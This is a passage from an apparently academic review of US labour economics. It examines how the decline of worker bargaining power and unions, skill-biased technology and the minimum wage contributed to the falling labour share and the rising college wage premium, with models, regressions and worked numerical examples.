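They counted only half of the industry and firm-size gaps as rent, because well-paying employers may attract more able people or offer less pleasant work. The industry gaps were about half as large when they followed workers who changed industry, which supports that choice. The table shows the results for non-financial companies as a percentage of net value added (output minus materials and depreciation).

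| Year | Union rents | Large-firm rents | Industry rents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 1986 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| 1996 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 2006 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 2016 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 |

Workers' rents fell by half, or 5.8 percentage points. The labour share in the same companies fell by 4.4 points, so the lost rents are large enough to account for that whole decline. The shift of jobs from factories to services explains about a third of the fall in union rents. These fell from 2.4 per cent in 1987 to 0.9 per cent in 2016, but would have fallen to 1.9 per cent if only the mix of industries had changed.

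The size of the fall depends on counting half of the large-firm and industry wage gaps as rent. These rents make up 3.6 of the 5.8 points. If only a quarter of the gaps were rent, the total fall would be about 3.9 points, slightly less than the fall in the labour share. But the method assumes that retail workers, non-union workers and employees of small firms earn no rent, so it misses any losses they suffered, including any from a lower minimum wage. Stansbury and Summers think that on balance they have understated the decline.

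They also estimate that between 1984 and 2016 rents fell as a share of pay by 8 percentage points for workers without a four-year degree and by 5.6 points for graduates. If the rest of each group's pay had stayed the same, this difference would have raised the college premium by 2.5 to 3 log points. That is close to the 3.1 log points that the decline in men's union membership accounts for directly, and the two estimates partly count the same effect. Because graduates lost rents too, lost rents would explain only about an eighth of the premium's 24-log-point rise between 1979 and 1999, even if they explained the whole fall in the labour share.

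### Weaker workers or stronger firms

Profits could also have risen because firms faced less competition and raised their prices. Stansbury and Summers show that economy-wide figures are not enough to tell this explanation from their own. Emmanuel Farhi and François Gourio had fitted a growth model to nine features of the US economy and concluded that prices rose from 8 per cent above cost in 1984–2000 to 15 per cent above it in 2001–16. Stansbury and Summers held the markup at 15 per cent throughout and let workers' share of pure profit vary. The model fitted just as well, with that share falling from 44 per cent to 2 per cent, which implies that workers lost 5.3 per cent of private output. Their estimate from pay gaps, spread over the whole business sector, is 4.1 per cent.

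They therefore look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. The pay advantage of large firms over small firms shrank by about a third, whereas it should have grown if large firms had gained market power and gone on sharing profits as before. Firms with more market power should also restrict output and hire fewer people. Yet unemployment was below 5 per cent for nearly half of the period from 1997 to 2019, and inflation stayed low. The weaker-bargaining explanation predicts that combination, because cheaper labour encourages hiring.

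In 29 industries, which employed about 30 per cent of private-sector workers, the observed return to capital rose between 1987 and 2016 while workers' rents fell. These industries account for 73 per cent of the rents that workers lost. If tougher competition had simply destroyed the rents, profits should have fallen too.

In the average industry, the labour share fell by 5.2 percentage points between 1997 and 2012. Stansbury and Summers associate 4.3 of those points with falling rents and only 0.5 with the rising concentration of sales in a few firms. But they calculate rents as a fraction of pay, so anything that lowers an industry's pay relative to its output, including automation, also lowers its measured rents. Some of the close relation between rents and the labour share therefore comes from how they calculate rents. The shrinking pay advantage of large firms is better evidence because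 it does not depend on the labour share.

Stansbury and Summers focus on how income is divided between labour and capital, and say only that it is plausible that workers' loss of power also widened pay gaps among them. Another economist, Juan Jacobo, claims that profits and the college premium rose together for the same reason.

### Profit as what is left after wages

*There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo 2023) combines technology and bargaining in one model. The model uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's task framework and ranks tasks by how much better people are at them than machines. Firms use capital for every task below a cut-off and labour for the rest. Automation raises the cut-off, while new tasks add work for people at the top of the ranking.

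Workers bargain with firms either individually or together. An individual's wage is

wage = b + P × (y − b)

where b is what being out of work is worth to the person, y is what one more worker adds to output, and P is bargaining power, between 0 and 1. If y is $30 an hour, b is $10 and P is 0.8, the wage is $26. If P falls to 0.7, the wage falls to $24.

P depends on whether the firm or the worker can find somebody else to deal with sooner. The firm does so first with probability T/(T + θ), where θ is the number of vacancies per unemployed worker and T is the firm's capacity to find people who will accept less. With one vacancy for each unemployed worker, the firm's chance is 50 per cent if T is 1 and 75 per cent if T is 3. Agreements that stop workers from moving to competitors raise T, and a higher minimum wage lowers it.

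In collective bargaining, a firm that reaches no agreement loses its whole workforce and has to hire again. Workers can then bargain over everything the firm produces, so their wage is higher than under individual bargaining. The average wage is a weighted mean of the individual and collective wages. Jacobo uses union membership, which averages 25 per cent over the period, as the weight on the collective wage.

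Jacobo's model is unusual in how it treats profit. In Krusell and colleagues' equipment model, firms count the return that investors require as a cost. In Jacobo's model, profit is what remains of a firm's sales after it pays wages and replaces worn-out capital, so wage bargaining helps to determine profit. Jacobo measures it as μ, the ratio of profit to the sum of wages and depreciation. Jacobo calls μ the rate of return of capital, but it is closer to a markup because it is profit per dollar of production costs. The rate of profit on capital invested is μ/(1 + μ) times output, divided by the value of the capital stock. Both rates reflect the average profits that firms actually make, which can differ from the return that investors require.

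The labour share then follows:

labour share = [1/(1 + μ)] × [1/(1 + z)]

z = [(1 − m)α(σ − 1)/(e^(α(σ−1)m) − 1)]^(1/σ) × k^((σ−1)/σ)

Here z is spending to replace worn-out capital per dollar of wages, so 1/(1 + z) is the share of wages in production costs. The variable m is the range of tasks that people do, which automation reduces. The other terms are α, the rate at which people's advantage grows from one task to the next; σ, the elasticity of substitution; and k, capital per worker adjusted for productivity.

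Suppose μ rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The first factor falls from 0.91 to 0.83. If wages make up 80 per cent of costs, the labour share falls from 73 to 67 per cent. With capital worth one and a half times a year's output, roughly the average in Jacobo's data, the rate of profit on capital rises from about 6 to 11 per cent. Automation could lower the labour share by the same amount with μ still at 0.10, if it cut wages from 80 to 73 per cent of costs. Jacobo therefore can't tell from the labour share alone which of the two happened, and needs other evidence. As long as automated tasks raise output and displace enough workers, the model predicts the following in the long run.

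| Change | Labour share | Profit relative to costs | Capital relative to output | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More automation | falls | rises | rises | rises |
| Weaker bargaining | falls | rises | falls | falls |

When workers' bargaining power weakens, firms use less capital because cheap labour makes some machines not worth buying. Jacobo gives the historical example of child labour, which made machinery unnecessary for some tasks in early factories, mines and farms.

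### Technology, institutions and both together

Jacobo applies the model to US data for 1947–2016. The analysis excludes finance, real estate, education, health and professional services, because official statisticians partly infer the output of these industries from the incomes the industries pay. Most parameters stay fixed, but union membership, productivity growth and the value of being out of work follow their yearly values in the data.

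Automation and T also vary. Jacobo infers automation from the observed ratio of capital to output and the observed profit rate, and sets T so that the model reproduces the efficient unemployment rate, the rate that wastes the least labour on job-seeking and recruiting. Economists calculate this rate as the square root of unemployment times vacancies, so 6 per cent unemployment and 3 per cent vacancies give 4.2 per cent.

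Jacobo then runs the model three times. One run lets only automation and productivity growth change, another lets only T, union membership and the value of being out of work change, and the last lets everything change.

| Series | Technology only | Institutions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Matches one published series | Matches another | Fits three of five measures, but not the two that clearly fall after 2000 |
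| Profitability | Misses the fall before 1980 and the recovery after it | Gets the direction right but understates the fall from the 1950s to the late 1970s | Follows the fall and the recovery |
| Capital relative to output | Matches | Fails | Matches |
| Unemployment and vacancies | Fails | Matches | Matches |

Some of these successes are weak evidence, because Jacobo chose the inputs to produce them. The automation series comes from the capital-output ratio, so a model that uses it will match that ratio, and T comes from a target that already combines unemployment and vacancies. The informative results are those for profitability and the labour share. The labour share can be matched with or without worker power, depending on whose data one uses, so the case for worker power rests mostly on profitability. Technology alone moves profitability in the wrong direction, which is a real failure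 for a technology-only account.

The automation series resembles independent measures based on US patents. The series for T implies that workers gained power from the 1940s to the 1970s and lost it afterwards, in line with the rise and fall of the real minimum wage, union membership and top income tax rates. Jacobo reports similar results with a different elasticity and a different unemployment target. *Back to the Surplus* (Jacobo 2022) used an earlier version of the model, which derived bargaining power from how long each side could hold out. It likewise attributed much of the fall in the labour share after 2000 to technology, and the recovery of profits and the fall in unemployment after 1980 to institutions, and found that neither alone was enough to explain all these changes.

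Jacobo tentatively attributes the political change to the Cold War. In this account, employers and governments accepted unions and a larger welfare state while communism looked like a serious rival, and lost interest once the Soviet economy fell behind. The evidence is that Soviet output per person relative to America's rose and fell at about the same time as support for labour. The comparison rests on one series with one peak, and Jacobo asks for better data on public attitudes.

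### Profits and the premium since the 1950s

Jacobo plots business profitability beside the college premium and finds that the two have moved together since the 1950s, most clearly since the mid-1960s. Both fell in the 1970s and rose from the early 1980s. Jacobo suggests that the surplus passing from labour to capital also reaches some employees, depending on their role in the firm. Managers gained when unions could no longer restrain their salaries. Bonuses and share options also tied part of their pay to profits, whether or not they had helped raise them, and lower top tax rates let them keep more of it.

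The model can't test this, because it contains only one kind of worker and the only pay gap it generates is between union and non-union workers. To produce a college premium, it would need to separate graduates from other workers and give each group its own tasks and bargaining strength. It could then be used to estimate how much of the 24 log points the estimated loss of power explains. As it stands, the model explains profits, and its only link to the premium is that two lines on a graph look similar.

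That resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Jacobo rescaled the markup and one measure of the premium so that both equal another measure of the premium in 1981. The graph can therefore show that the series turn at about the same time, but not how much the premium should rise when profits rise by a given amount. The series share one main turning point, around 1980, when many other things in the American economy also changed direction. The 1960s fit less well, because graduates' relative pay rose between 1963 and 1971 in Katz and Murphy's data, while the profitability series began declining at some point in that decade. The flat premium after 2000 is a further difficulty.

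The idea that skilled staff shared in the surplus is also hard to reconcile with Stansbury and Summers's finding that graduates as a group lost rents, though fewer than other workers did. Any graduates who gained were probably a small number of top earners, whose pay the Current Population Survey records poorly. Many other graduates are teachers or nurses, whose employers often make no profit to share.

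Even a close correlation between profits and the premium would not show what causes what. Weaker bargaining could raise both, as Jacobo suggests. Automation could also raise both, since it raises profits in the long run in Jacobo's model, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find that it widens pay gaps between education groups. The failure of the technology-only run counts against this explanation, though that run assumes that all workers are alike. Jacobo also raises the possibility that profitable firms want more skilled staff. Higher profits would then raise the premium by increasing demand for graduates, which would appear in the canonical model as a shift in relative demand.

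Jacobo accepts that skills and education may matter a great deal for pay, presents the result as adding to the evidence for skill-biased technical change, and leaves the link between profits and the demand for skill to future research. Jacobo also warns that the combined government data behind the profit and premium series are experimental and contain measurement problems.

Jacobo thinks a bias towards skill is unlikely to have been an independent cause of the sharp rise in the premium, because demand for skilled workers probably depends on profitability. But graduates' share of employment rose along with their pay. Sharing profits with graduates would explain the higher pay, but it gives a firm no reason to employ more of them. Higher profits would also have to make graduates more useful to the firm, and the model has no mechanism for that.

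## Do the long wage series favour technology or institutions?

Business profits and the college premium both started to rise around 1980. Around the same time, the real minimum wage began to fall, growth in the supply of graduates slowed and computers spread through offices. Because so many possible causes began together, economists have looked closely at what happened next. A technology that keeps spreading should keep raising the premium, while a change in policy may raise it only once.

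### One jump or a steady climb

In 2002 the labour economists David Card and John DiNardo argued against the technology account. Computers kept spreading through the 1990s, so if they had widened pay gaps in 1982, they should have widened them much further by 1995. In their reply, *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Autor and colleagues summarise the revisionist case as the view that inequality rose in a single episode in the early 1980s, mainly because the real minimum wage fell.

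The minimum wage does fit the timing. Autor and colleagues compare it with the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of hourly pay from 1973 to 2005, and find that the minimum alone accounts for 71 per cent of the variation in the gap. A minimum 10 log points lower was associated with a gap about 7.4 log points wider.

Only 2.6 of that gap's 7.4 log points are in the lower half of the distribution, where a wage floor acts. The other 4.8 are between the median and the 90th percentile, where a wage floor can hardly matter. Controlling for the supply of graduates, unemployment and a time trend shrinks the link with the upper half to 1.0 log point, but it remains statistically significant. At least part of the correlation must therefore come from something else that moved with the minimum wage. Congress may have let the minimum fall partly because labour market changes were already making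 a higher minimum more costly for employers.

The upper half of the wage distribution also kept widening after the lower half had stopped, and accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the growth in men's 90/10 gap from 1980 to 2005. The episode Card and DiNardo described was therefore real but confined to the lower half.

Lemieux had added a second argument to theirs. As the workforce became older and better educated, it included more of the people whose pay varies most, so measured inequality could rise even if employers paid the same for any given skill. Autor and colleagues agree that this explains all of the small rise between 1989 and 2005 in the 90/10 wage gap among men of the same age and schooling. But that rise of 2.8 log points combines an increase of 4.0 in the upper half with a fall of 1.3 in the lower half, and the changing workforce explains neither well. This problem largely does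 not affect the college premium, because economists calculate it with a fixed mix of workers.

The college premium did not follow the path of inequality in either half of the wage distribution. Among men with exactly a four-year degree, it rose by 13.3 log points between 1979 and 1987, only 4.5 between 1988 and 1997, and 9.0 between 1997 and 2005. The gap between men with postgraduate degrees and high-school graduates grew by 15.4, 15.7 and 12.0 log points over almost the same periods, so the steady growth was mostly among postgraduates. For men who stopped at a bachelor's degree, "a jump and then a slowdown" is a fair description, and Card and DiNardo's timing argument is stronger for them than for the 90/50 gap.

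The minimum wage may not have caused the jump. When Autor and colleagues estimate the equation for the premium separately by experience, a lower minimum raises the premium for workers in their first 20 years of work but has no detectable effect for those with more experience. The premium for workers with 20 to 29 years of experience nevertheless rose by 23 log points between 1980 and 2005. The estimate for the youngest workers is also suspiciously large. It implies that the fall in the real minimum during the 1980s raised their premium by more than ten log points, whereas DiNardo and colleagues, using reweighting, attributed a rise of only about two log points among young men to that fall.

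Employment offers a further test, because employers should have hired more low-paid workers if a falling wage floor had been the main cause. In the 1980s, however, the occupations whose workers had the least schooling lost employment share and those with the most schooling gained it, and wage growth followed the same order. In the 1990s both wages and employment did better at the top and the bottom than in the middle. Autor and colleagues find that wages and employment moved together in both decades, though the evidence for the 1990s is weaker. A shift in employers' demand would produce this pattern, but imports and outsourcing also shift demand, so the pattern is not specific evidence for computers.

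### The demand that went missing in the 1990s

The technology account also has a timing problem. Autor and colleagues re-estimated Katz and Murphy's equation on the original years, 1963–87, and got a similar result, with a trend that raised the premium by 2.6 log points a year. When they applied the equation to the actual supply of graduates in later years, it predicted the premium well until 1992 but then predicted a much larger rise than occurred.

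To fit the whole period up to 2005, Autor and colleagues had to let the trend in their model slow after 1992, from 2.6 to 1.8 log points a year. At their estimated elasticity of substitution of about 1.6, this means that growth in relative demand for graduates fell from 4.2 per cent a year to 2.9. If computers simply raised demand for graduates, that growth should have sped up, because firms were investing heavily in computers in those years. Adding the minimum wage and the unemployment rate to the model reduces the slowdown but does not remove it. They call the slowdown a puzzle, and suggest that computers were replacing routine work in the middle of the pay scale instead of favouring more skilled workers at every level.

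Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2021), in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, deny that the slowdown happened. One of their two changes to the canonical model is to separate the price of skill from the amount of skill each worker has. Relative to high-school workers of the same years, a graduate of 2000 may have learned more than a graduate of 1965, and the usual measures of the premium count that as a higher price of skill.

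To isolate the price, they use workers near the end of their careers, aged 50 to 59 for graduates and 46 to 55 for high-school workers. They assume that people of this age have stopped adding to their skills. If the pay of a given generation changes from one year to the next at that stage, the market must have changed what it pays for the same skill. Dividing each group's total pay by this price gives the amount of skill it supplied. The equation for the premium then becomes

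log premium = [(σ − 1)/σ] × (log relative technology + log relative quality) − (1/σ) × log relative supply

where relative quality is the skill of the average graduate compared with that of the average high-school worker, beyond what age, sex and schooling predict. Between 1980 and 2000 the premium rose by about 23 log points. Bowlus and colleagues attribute two thirds of this to better-quality graduates. Technology added about 20 log points, and the growing supply of graduates took away about 12.

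They also measure technology directly, replacing the smooth curve over time with a straight-line trend and private investment in computers, software and other information equipment as a share of GDP. This investment grew fast in the 1990s, fell sharply after 2000 and partly recovered after 2010. On this measure, the bias towards skill sped up in the 1990s, slowed after the dot-com crash and returned to its earlier path after the recession of 2008–09. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between 5 and 6.5, much higher than Katz and Murphy's 1.41, so the supply of graduates affects their pay much less.

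Measured investment is better evidence than an unexplained trend, because it could have failed to fit. But it is unclear how much the good fit shows. The equations have 55 annual observations, and the better-fitting ones use both computers and software, each with a squared term. In one of these equations, extra spending on computers lowers the relative price of graduates' skill when such spending is below about 0.5 per cent of GDP and raises it above that level. Software has the opposite pattern, with a turning point at about 1.1 per cent. It is hard to think of a technology that works this way, and a flexible curve could easily produce the pattern.

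Bowlus and colleagues also try a version that uses no investment data and lets technology jump in any recession, on the theory that firms may lose least by reorganising in a slump. In its simplest form, the largest jump comes in 1982 and adds 4.5 log points to the price of graduates' skill. But the equation includes neither unions nor the minimum wage, so anything else that shifted pay in 1982, which is also the date of Card and DiNardo's episode, would appear as technology.

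Some of the two thirds that Bowlus and colleagues attribute to quality could also be due to institutions. If seniority rules protected older high-school workers in the 1980s while younger ones could no longer get union jobs, the rules would have slowed the growth of the pay gap among older workers. The method would treat that slow growth as the true change in the price of skill, and the wider gap among the young as proof that young graduates had become more skilled.

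Their data on age fit Card and Lemieux's prediction that the wide gap would follow particular generations through their careers. The steep rise ended around 1990 among workers with about five years of experience, around 2000 among those with 15 years and around 2010 among those with 25. Slower growth in the supply of graduates explains this pattern, but better graduates or a lifelong loss of access to union jobs would explain it equally well. A lower minimum wage fits less well, because its effect should fade as workers move up the pay scale.

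### Putting unions into the equation

In 1992 John Bound and George Johnson compared four explanations for the pay changes of the 1980s and concluded that biased technical change was the major cause, while the loss of well-paid union and manufacturing jobs explained little. They inferred the effect of technical change largely from what the other explanations left unexplained. In a 2007 article in *Politics and Society*, researchers instead assumed that the technical bias had been steady and attributed the remainder to unions. Both results depend heavily on which cause the researchers chose to measure as the remainder.

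A better test would put union density and the supply of graduates into one equation, over a period that includes both the rise and the decline of unions. For decades the data did not exist, because the Current Population Survey had no question on union membership until 1973, when density was already falling. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century*, filled the gap with opinion polls. Gallup had regularly asked people whether anyone in their household belonged to a union, and more than 500 surveys from 1936 to 1986, most of them Gallup's, gave about 980,000 answers.

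The early polls were not representative. George Gallup wanted the opinions of voters, so the samples contained too few Southerners, very few black Southerners and too many educated people. Interviewers also had wide discretion and preferred pleasant neighbourhoods. Farber and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the census, and their main results held with or without the weights. According to the polls, 11 to 15 per cent of households included a union member in the late 1930s. The share roughly doubled during the Second World War and peaked in the early 1950s.

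In the polls, a person around 1960 was about five percentage points less likely to live in a union household for each extra year of schooling. The figure had been two to three points in the 1930s, and by 2000 it was zero. Throughout the period, union households had family incomes 10 to 20 log points higher than similar non-union households, and this advantage shrank by about four log points with each extra year of schooling. At their peak, unions thus had less-educated members and a larger income advantage for the less educated, the two features that let them narrow the premium in Card's data from the 1970s.

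Farber and colleagues estimated the total effect of unions using the reweighting method of DiNardo and colleagues. They simulated an economy without unions by reweighting non-union households to resemble the whole population. On this method, unions explain about a quarter of the fall in the Gini coefficient, a summary measure of income inequality, between 1936 and 1968, and about an eighth of its rise from 1968 to 2014.

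Farber and colleagues attribute to unions 20 per cent of the fall in the college premium from 1936 to 1968 and 88 per cent of its rise from 1968 to 2014. But their premium is the gap in household income, and it rose by only 6.9 log points over the later period. Of the 6.1 points they attribute to unions, 3.9 come from changes in the incomes of union households relative to others, and only 2.2 from the fall in membership. This last figure is close to the direct effects of union decline calculated from Card's figures, and it is small beside the 24 log points by which the premium in individual pay rose between 1979 and 1999.

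The method leaves out any effect of unions on non-members. To include it, Farber and colleagues took the equation that Goldin and Katz had used and added union density:

log premium = β × density + γ × log relative supply + a curve in time + other controls

The regression uses data from 1940 to 2014 and includes a cubic time trend. Some versions also control for the minimum wage, unemployment and the top rate of income tax. Without these controls, the estimate of β is −1.09 (standard error 0.48), so one more percentage point of density goes with a college premium 1.09 log points lower. With them, the estimate is −1.12, but the standard error of 0.69 is too large to rule out zero. The coefficient on the supply of graduates is −0.59 without the controls and −0.57 with them, about the same as in studies that leave out unions. Adding unions therefore barely changes the estimated effect of supply,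 so density can only account for changes in the premium that would otherwise be attributed to the time trend.

### Density and the trend

Between 1979 and 2000 union density fell by about half a percentage point a year, in something close to a straight line. This creates a problem for the equation. Suppose that the premium depends on supply, on technology that raises it by g log points a year, and on unions, which lower it by h log points for every percentage point of density:

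log premium = c − (1/σ) × log relative supply + g × year − h × density

If density starts at d and falls by exactly half a point a year, it equals d − 0.5 × year. Substituting this gives

log premium = (c − h × d) − (1/σ) × log relative supply + (g + 0.5h) × year

Only the sum g + 0.5h can be estimated from the data, not g and h separately. In Autor and colleagues' version of the equation, the total trend is 2.6 log points a year. Technology could account for all of it. Technology could also account for 2.05 and unions for 0.55, which is what a union effect of 1.09 log points per percentage point of density implies. Even an absurdly large union effect of 5.2 would fit the data equally well, with no contribution from technology.

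The regression can estimate the effect of union density only from its departures from a straight-line trend. Density fell faster in the early 1980s, so the estimate for this period depends on a few years that also contained a deep recession, a frozen minimum wage and slower growth in the supply of graduates. The rise of the unions in the 1940s ought to help, but the premium is available only once a decade, from the census, until annual surveys begin in the 1960s, so only a few of the 54 observations come from before then.

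The estimate also varies with the assumed shape of the time trend, as Farber and colleagues show in their appendix. The table gives the main versions. The last column multiplies each estimate by a 10 percentage point fall in union density, roughly the fall between 1979 and 1999, when the premium rose by 24 log points. This assumes that the share of households with a union member fell as fast as the share of workers in unions, which is approximately true.

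| Regression | Effect of one more point of density on the premium (log points) | Standard error | Rise in the premium from a 10-point fall in density (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, quadratic curve, with controls | −1.97 | 0.45 | 19.7 |
| National, cubic curve, with controls | −1.12 | 0.69 | 11.2 |
| National, quartic curve, with controls | −0.99 | 0.50 | 9.9 |
| National, cubic curve, no controls | −1.09 | 0.48 | 10.9 |
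| National, cubic curve, no controls, Gallup density only | −0.78 | 0.36 | 7.8 |
| States, no controls | −0.19 | 0.14 | 1.9 |
| States, with controls | −0.21 | 0.13 | 2.1 |

Replacing the quadratic curve with a quartic one halves the estimated effect of unions, from four fifths of the rise in the premium to two fifths, and economic theory gives no reason to prefer either curve. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the cubic version without controls runs from about 2 to 20 log points, which is consistent with unions having hardly mattered or having explained most of the rise. Farber and colleagues treat the national estimates as an upper bound. They also point out that there is a theoretical reason to include the supply of graduates in the equation, but none to include union density.

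The technology account has the same weakness. The supply of graduates grew fast until about 1982 and more slowly afterwards, and that bend lets economists separate the effect of supply from the trend. When Bowlus and colleagues fit the standard equation with a straight-line trend to 1988–2008 alone, the estimate implies that more graduates raise the premium, which contradicts the model. A regression that includes the 1960s and 1970s gives a plausible estimate because it covers the bend. Union density had no such clear bend after the mid-1950s, so adding more recent years does not help identify its effect.

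### Comparing states

The obvious remedy is to compare states. Michigan and South Carolina had access to the same computers but differed greatly in union density. Because the Gallup polls recorded each person's state, Farber and colleagues could calculate density for every state and year from 1937. They then related it to the college premium in each state, controlling for permanent differences between states, the supply of graduates, and nationwide changes in each year. These controls remove the effect of any technology that raised the premium equally in every state.

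Small samples in the less populous states make union density noisy, which biases its estimated effect towards zero. The correction splits each state's Gallup answers at random into two halves and uses density in one half to predict density in the other. Sampling errors in the two halves are unrelated, so the prediction reflects only true differences in density. This increases the estimated effect by about half.

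One more percentage point of union density in a state goes with a college premium 0.19 to 0.21 log points lower, about a fifth of the national estimate. Farber and colleagues describe this as significant, but the estimate without controls is not, and the one with controls is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimate stays between 0.17 and 0.21 after controlling for each state's mix of industries, minimum wage and political leanings, or allowing separate trends for every state.

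Annual figures for the premium in each state start only in the 1970s, so most of the 1,960 observations come from the years when unions were shrinking and the premium was rising. This makes the panel more relevant to the dispute than the wartime evidence. A 10-point fall in union density would have raised the premium by about two log points, or a twelfth of the 24-log-point rise. The largest effect within the confidence interval is under five log points.

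If the union pay advantage is 20 log points, the direct effect on members' own pay would produce an effect of about 0.2 log points per percentage point, which is about what the state comparison finds. The state comparison therefore suggests that effects on non-members within a state are not large. For the national estimate of 1.09 to hold, the effects on non-members would have to be several times as large as the direct effect.

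The panel's estimate of unions' effect could be too low or too high. Controlling for national changes in each year removes the nationwide effect of technology, but it also removes any nationwide effect of unions. If the General Motors contracts of the 1950s set a standard for employers in states with few union members, or if the defeat of the air traffic controllers in 1981 emboldened employers everywhere, the comparison between states would not capture those effects. The estimate could be too high because new technology did not reach all states equally, and automation may have had its largest effect in the manufacturing states where unions were strong. In that case, the estimate would include some of automation's effect.

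### Two shocks in the 1930s and 1940s

To show that unions themselves reduced inequality, Farber and colleagues needed changes in union density that were unrelated to local pay. They used two national policies that had far more effect in some states than in others. The Wagner Act of 1935, which the Supreme Court upheld by five votes to four in 1937, gave most private-sector workers a legal right to organise. During the Second World War, the government let unions enrol new workers automatically at firms with defence contracts.

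They measured each state's exposure to the Wagner Act by the number of workers who joined unions through official elections and large recognition strikes between 1935 and 1938. They measured exposure to the war by the value of defence contracts from 1940 to 1945. Both figures are per head of population. States with greater exposure gained more union members. They compared changes in inequality between 1929 and 1938, and between 1938 and 1947, with the gains in union density that these exposures predict.

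With both shocks pooled, a 10-point rise in union density lowers the top tenth's share of a state's income by 6.2 percentage points and raises the labour share by 3.3. Without Michigan, the state most exposed to both shocks, the figures are 5.6 and 2.3. The wartime shock alone implies a fall in the top tenth's share four times as large as the Wagner Act shock alone does, and the confidence interval for the Wagner Act estimate includes zero.

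War production could have narrowed pay gaps without unions, for instance by raising demand for factory workers. Farber and colleagues tested this using the Korean War, when much the same states won the contracts but the government attached no pro-union conditions. They found no unusual change in union density or inequality in those states. They also found no lasting effect on the share of jobs in manufacturing. These checks make a good case that unions helped narrow pay gaps in the 1940s, and they support Goldin and Katz's view that market forces alone cannot explain how far the gaps narrowed.

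But neither outcome measures the college premium. The census figures used to calculate the premium go back only to 1940, so there is no state premium for 1929 or 1938. The top tenth's share includes profits and executives' salaries, and unions may have reduced both without changing the gap between an ordinary graduate and a high-school worker. Unions at the time had also just organised the largest US employers, including General Motors, Ford and US Steel. Farber and colleagues warn against applying the results to other periods.

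No comparable shock covers the 1980s and 1990s. Farber and colleagues tried to use right-to-work laws, which forbid contracts that require workers to pay union dues, as another source of outside variation, but the laws' effect on union density was not robust enough. For the decades when the premium rose most, economists therefore rely on the state panel, which takes the fall in density as given. If technology contributed to the decline of unions, part of the union effect estimated from the panel is due to technology.

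## Did technology weaken the unions?

Most estimates of how union decline affected the college premium treat that decline as an independent cause. But if new technology made unions harder to hold together, some of the effect credited to institutions is due to technology. Later work starts from the model that Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante built in *Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality* (2001). They argue that skill-biased technical change was the underlying cause of rising inequality and that union decline enlarged its effect.

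### When skilled workers leave

A union that narrows pay gaps costs its most productive members money. They accept this as long as they would lose more by leaving. Skill-biased technical change raises what they could earn elsewhere, and once it has raised it enough, they leave.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their two sectors with software and textiles. Software firms employ only skilled workers, and everyone who pays for an education goes there. Everyone else starts in a textile mill without knowing whether they will turn out to be skilled, and fewer than half do. Changing employer is hard because a newcomer has to learn how the new firm works. The mill's workers then vote on a pay scale, and the unskilled majority chooses one that takes as much as it can from skilled members without driving them out. Because the mill only breaks even, the union can only move money from one group of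 workers to another.

Let s and u be the hourly output of a skilled and an unskilled worker in the mill, and f the share of mill workers who are skilled. A is a skilled worker's output in software relative to the mill, and e is the cost of moving, spread over each hour of work. The union must pay skilled members at least A × s − e, which leaves

unskilled pay = u + [f/(1 − f)] × [e − (A − 1) × s]

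The last bracket is the amount the union takes from each skilled member. It shrinks as A rises and reaches zero when s equals e/(A − 1). Beyond that point, unskilled workers gain nothing from a union.

Suppose a skilled mill worker produces $24 an hour and an unskilled one $15, a quarter of the workers are skilled, and moving to a software firm costs a skilled worker $6 an hour. If software firms pay $26.40, a skilled worker who moved would keep $20.40, so the union can hold skilled pay down to $20.40 without losing those workers. The remaining $3.60 that each skilled worker produces gives three unskilled workers an extra $1.20 each. The table shows what happens as software pay rises.

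| Software pay | Pay of skilled mill workers | Pay of unskilled mill workers | Gap between them (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26.40 | $20.40 | $16.20 | 23 |
| $28.80 | $22.80 | $15.40 | 39 |
| $30.00 | $24.00 | $15.00 | 47 |
| $31.20 | They leave and earn $31.20 | $15.00 | 73 |

Skilled workers leave once software firms pay more than $30. With no union, the mill would have paid $24 and $15 from the start, and the same rise in software pay would have widened the gap by 26 log points, from 47 to 73. With a union, the gap widens by 50 log points. Only technology changed, but the union's collapse nearly doubles its effect on the gap. Unskilled pay also falls by $1.20 an hour, which resembles the fall in high-school men's real earnings that is hard to produce with the canonical model.

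However, this amplification occurs among workers without a degree. Graduates work in software and never join the union. While the union lasts, the average mill worker earns $17.25, the same as without a union, so the union doesn't affect the gap between that average and software pay. The loss of unions could widen the college premium only if unions had held down graduates' salaries or won workers a share of profits, and this version of the model allows neither.

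Acemoglu and colleagues describe two ways union membership can fall. Young people can choose college and never take a union job, and older skilled members can leave later. In a long-running household survey, membership fell much faster among men under 30 than among older men until the late 1980s. In manufacturing, it fell sharply among the middle-aged after 1988. This pattern fits the model, but young workers would also lose access to union jobs first if factories simply stopped hiring.

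The unions in this version only redistribute income, but Acemoglu and colleagues also consider unions that make training possible. An employer who must pay skilled and unskilled workers similar wages gains by training the unskilled, because their output rises by more than their pay. The union protects this arrangement by stopping other firms from poaching trained workers. Skilled members who leave ignore how their departure harms the others, so such a union can break up even when it benefits the workforce as a whole.

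### How much of the decline technology explains

The model describes a mechanism but does not estimate the size of its effect. Dinlersoz and Greenwood (2012) tried to estimate it in *The Rise and Fall of Unions in the U.S.*, using a model in which technology can strengthen unions as well as weaken them. Their union organises only unskilled workers, starting at the most productive firms, which can pay most. Each additional member costs more to recruit. When unskilled labour becomes more productive, the union gains more from organising and grows.

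Early in the twentieth century, mass production replaced many skilled mechanics with operators doing routine machine work. In Detroit's metal industries in 1891, skilled mechanics were 39 per cent of the workforce. At Ford in 1913, mechanics and junior foremen were 2 per cent, and half the workers were operators. After the mid-1950s, computers and programmable machine tools began to replace such operators.

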